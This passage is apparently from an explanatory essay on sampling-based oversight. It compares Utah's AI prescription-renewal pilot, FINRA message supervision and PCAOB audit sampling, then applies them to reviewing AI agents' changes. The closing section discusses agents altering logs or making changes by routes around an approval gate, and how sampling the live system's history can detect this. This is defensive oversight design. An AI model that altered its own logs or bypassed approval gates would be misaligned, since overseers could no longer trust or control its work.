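The change matters most for drugs that few patients take. Suppose blood thinners make up 1% of renewals. A total of 250 renewals would include two or three of them on average, with an 8% chance of including none. If blood thinners form their own group, as they do in the agreement's drug list, physicians must now review 250 blood thinner renewals, which would take until the pilot had handled about 25,000 renewals overall. Differences between drugs in the same group could still be missed, since a few common blood pressure drugs could make up most of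 the 250 heart prescriptions.

About seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one. In July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon. The agreement's first term ended in October 2026, and the state says continuing beyond it requires a new decision.

### What the first five months measured

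The state published results for the first five months in May. Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the number of cases, but the percentages work out as follows for every 1,000 requests:

| What happened | Requests per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal (72%) | 720 |
| – First physician agreed (91% of these) | 655 |
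| – First physician wanted more information, but the second approved | 43 |
| – Neither physician approved | 22 |
| AI passed the case to a physician (28%) | 280 |
| – Physician agreed that this was right (69% of these) | 193 |
| – Physician thought the AI was overly cautious (31% of these) | 87 |

The first two physician rows for renewals add up to the 97% that the state reports as approved by the first or second physician. That figure is flattering because the second physician saw only cases the first had questioned, so a second opinion could turn an objection into an approval but never the reverse. If second physicians reviewed every renewal and objected as often as first ones, both might object to 3%, only the first to 6%, and only the second to another 6%. Both would then approve 85%.

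Utah's newer treatment pilots must reach at least 95% agreement with physicians before they advance. Doctronic's system would meet that standard on the combined verdict but not on the first physician's verdict. Doctronic's 2025 agreement lists the rate of agreement with physicians as a benchmark but does not set a required figure.

Agreement between the AI and the physicians also doesn't prove that a renewal was right. Doctronic's own physicians judged whether each renewal was appropriate given what the AI had collected. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) notes that a record of dispensed drugs omits information such as laboratory results, blood pressure readings and new diagnoses. If a patient has developed kidney disease and doesn't mention it, the AI and the physician may agree on a renewal that is wrong.

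The memo defends the pilot by arguing that many ordinary renewals rest on no better information. A covering doctor may clear a queue of requests with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can issue some emergency refills from the pharmacy's own records. The comparison is fair, but the memo also concedes that a patient's history matters most in treating chronic disease, which the pilot does. The memo recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their full records or take a free telehealth appointment, without requiring either.

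The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, says that clinicians agree with the AI about as often as they agree with each other. If so, collecting more agreement data of this kind won't reveal much. Finding mistakes that the AI and its reviewers share would require fuller records or a check on patients' outcomes.

### What 250 reviews can establish

The answer depends on what counts as an error. If the five-month percentages held for 250 recommended renewals, and none of them would have seriously harmed anyone, the results would be:

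| What counts as an error | Errors found in 250 | Plausible true rate |
|---|---|---|
| The first physician wants more information | About 22 | 6–13% |
| Neither physician approves | About 8 | 1–6% |
| The renewal would cause serious harm | 0 | Up to 1.2% |

A sample of 250 reviews is enough to show whether physicians broadly accept the AI's recommendations, but far too few to show that serious harm is rare. Even if reviewers found no seriously harmful renewals and missed nothing, by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as about 12 per 1,000.

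The state's other evidence is mildly reassuring. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page said that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated its disagreements with physicians as posing at most a minor-to-moderate risk. But physicians were authorising every renewal at the time, so the lack of reported serious incidents reflects the combined performance of the AI and the physicians.

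Excessive caution is also an error, because a patient who has to wait for a physician may miss doses. The state said it welcomed overcaution in a new system and wasn't rushing to reduce it. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare the company could tune the system to approve more. That would help some of the 87 patients in every 1,000 whose cases didn't need a physician. But the system would also renew prescriptions in harder cases, and reviews done before the change would provide little evidence about those.

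### The dispute over removing the physician

In a letter of 20 April 2026 signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The signers said they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that a clinician must reassess the dose, side effects and interactions at every refill, because otherwise a patient may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

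The state refused the next day. Officials wrote in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a licensed physician was reviewing every refill, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They could also change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks.

This is a good answer about phase one, but the board's objection applies mainly to the later phases. The American College of Physicians likewise objected to any system that approves renewals without a physician's review at the time. In phase two, a physician who checks a renewal soon after it is issued can still phone the patient, and many problems with long-term drugs take weeks to develop. In phase three, a monthly review might come after the patient has finished a 30-day supply, and at least 90% of renewals would get no routine review.

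Critics also asked who would be liable for the AI's errors. Doctronic's terms of service said that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) raised this in March, along with the lack of any plan for independent evaluation. In May, Utah proposed deleting the disclaimer. It now says that companies in its pilots may not broadly disclaim liability and must either insure themselves against harm caused by the AI or set aside their own funds to cover it. The state has also begun an outside evaluation.

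A licensed physician's name still appears on every renewal. But under the agreement, Utah won't enforce several professional conduct rules against a physician whose only part in a renewal is to be its named prescriber, although patients can still sue. The company therefore seems more responsible for an unsampled renewal than the physician, who may never have seen the case.

The memo also proposed tighter rules for riskier drugs. One was to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, which the state has since done. Another was to ask patients taking any of three drugs that reduce clotting about bleeding before every refill, and to send the case to a physician if any answer was worrying. These measures may prevent more harm than a larger sample would, because they apply to every patient who takes the drugs.

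In October, Utah expanded from renewals to first prescriptions, in a launch that also includes physical therapy (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). The first prescriptions come from another company, Nolla Health, and are only for acne treatments applied to the skin. According to *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026), a physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI prescribes alone and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians check a weekly sample.

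A hundred clean reviews would rule out only harm rates above about 3%. This is easier to accept for an acne cream than for a heart drug, especially since Nolla's system can choose only from pre-approved treatments. The state also requires companies in these newer treatment pilots to report any severe reaction within 24 hours. Such a report stops the AI from acting alone and brings back full human review. This rule could matter more than the sample, because the company can hear about severe reactions in patients outside the sample.

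### How brokerage firms supervise messages

Brokerage staff send far too many messages for supervisors to read them all. FINRA, the US industry's self-regulator, deals with this in Rule 3110. A licensed supervisor must review certain kinds of message, including customer complaints and instructions about money. For the rest, each firm decides how much to read based on risk. (FINRA began reviewing its rules in 2025, so firms should check the current text.)

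Brokerage firms commonly use both keyword searches and random samples to choose which messages to review. FINRA's 2007 guidance on electronic messages sets no minimum percentage, but says the amount reviewed must be reasonable and that an employee with a disciplinary history may need closer review. The firm must record who reviewed a message, when, and what they did about any significant problem. Under FINRA's rule, merely opening a message doesn't count as reviewing it, and a similar rule would be useful for approval buttons.

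The firm has final responsibility for supervising messages, including those nobody read, and a supervisor who delegates the reading also remains responsible. Missing a bad message does not by itself mean the firm failed to supervise. Regulators ask whether its system was reasonably designed and whether people followed it. The broker who wrote the message is responsible for its content, whether or not anyone sampled it.

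A firm must follow up on red flags such as a complaint, a suspicious phrase or an unusual trade, typically by reading more messages from the person involved. No fixed number of bad messages triggers this wider review, so the firm can use its judgment but can also ignore red flags.

Brokerage firms must generally prevent supervisors from supervising their own work or reporting to the people they supervise. Each firm also tests its procedures and reports the results to senior management every year. FINRA examines the firms, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees FINRA.

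A sample, however large, can't include messages that the firm never recorded. In December 2021, JPMorgan's brokerage business agreed to pay the SEC $125 million for failing to keep records of business messages that employees had sent over WhatsApp, text and personal email. Similarly, an organisation that samples only the changes its agents submit for approval will miss any changes they make by another route.

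### How auditors test transactions

An auditor gives an opinion on a company's accounts after examining only some of its transactions. AS 2315, a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), sets the rules for choosing and interpreting these samples in audits of US public companies.

The auditor first decides how large an error in an account would be tolerable, then individually checks any item whose error alone could exceed that amount. The auditor samples the rest, giving every item a chance of selection, and projects the errors found onto the whole population sampled. In the standard's example, an auditor checks 50 of 1,000 items and finds overstatements of $3,000. Since the sample is one-twentieth of the population, the projected error is $60,000.

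An organisation with 1,000 changes a week could do the same. If engineers check 100 at random and find one mistake that would cost $50,000, they should report a projected loss of $500,000 for the week rather than one corrected mistake. Someone would have to individually examine any change that could cost $50 million, so it would never go into the sample.

AS 2315 also distinguishes the risk that a sample is unrepresentative from the risk that an auditor examines an error and misses it. A larger sample reduces only the first risk. The second risk corresponds to a low catch rate, and better planning and supervision of the auditors reduce it.

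The company's management is responsible for the accounts, including every transaction the auditor didn't test. The auditor needs enough evidence to support an opinion on the accounts as a whole, and offers reasonable assurance, not a guarantee. If the error projected from the sample is close to the tolerable amount, the auditor must consider whether the true error might exceed it, and may need to test more. Fraud normally requires a wider inquiry than an honest mistake of the same size, because it casts doubt on other records and on the people who produced them.

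Before the audit firm issues its opinion, a reviewer from outside the audit team examines the main judgments. The PCAOB then inspects a selection of audits, every year for firms with more than 100 public company clients and at least every three years for smaller ones. In 39% of the audits it reviewed in its 2024 inspections, auditors had lacked enough evidence for their opinion. The PCAOB chooses many audits because they look risky, so the figure for all audits is probably lower. But it is high enough to show why auditors' work needs outside inspection, even though the profession has licences, written standards and a century of practice.

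### Which of these conditions AI agents meet

In all three fields, people settled most of the important questions before anyone drew a sample:

| | Utah, phase three | Brokerage messages | Financial audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers for unsampled items | The company, with a physician named on the prescription | The firm, its supervisors and the sender | Management for the accounts, the auditor for the opinion |
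| What triggers wider review | The state can demand a plan, change the terms or end the pilot | Complaints and other red flags | Projected errors near the tolerable amount, or signs of fraud |
| Who checks the checker | The state, with outside evaluators | Internal testing, FINRA and the SEC | A second reviewer and the PCAOB |

Organisations that use AI agents can meet some of these conditions easily. They can name an owner who answers for every change, set a tolerable loss, and decide in advance what happens if the projected loss exceeds it. Agents' work can also leave a more detailed record than a broker's phone call or a doctor's quick decision, provided the agents can't alter the logs.

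Checking that the record is complete requires sampling from a different source. Auditors can't find a missing bill by sampling the bills a company has recorded, so they may sample later payments instead and check whether the bills they paid were recorded. The organisation should likewise sample changes from the live system's own history and trace each one back to an agent's proposal. A change with no matching proposal would show that there is a way around the gate.

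Deterrence carries over less well to AI agents. If a broker sends 50 improper messages and the firm reads a random 5% of all messages, there is a 92% chance that it reads at least one of the 50, and the broker could then lose their licence. This risk presumably makes most brokers behave better, even in messages that nobody reads. An agent has no licence to lose, so sampling protects its unreviewed work only through the repairs that follow a bad sample. But those repairs can be applied to every copy of the agent at once, which is not possible with a firm's brokers.

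Decisions in these fields, like agents' changes, differ in how easy mistakes are to correct. A brokerage firm can repay a customer, and a company can correct its accounts, though often not before investors have lost money. Nobody can undo a stroke caused by the wrong drug, so sampling is harder to justify in Utah's pilot.

Most organisations will find outside checking the hardest condition to meet. Nobody inspects a typical company's review of its agents the way the PCAOB inspects audits, and the reviewers usually work for the company that wants the changes approved. Doctronic's physicians were in the same position until the state began an independent evaluation. An organisation could start small by having engineers from another department or company repeat 20 of each week's 100 sampled reviews without seeing the original verdicts. At 10 minutes each, this would take about three hours and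 20 minutes a week. Unlike Utah's second physicians, the engineers should reread changes the first reviewer approved as well as those the first reviewer questioned.
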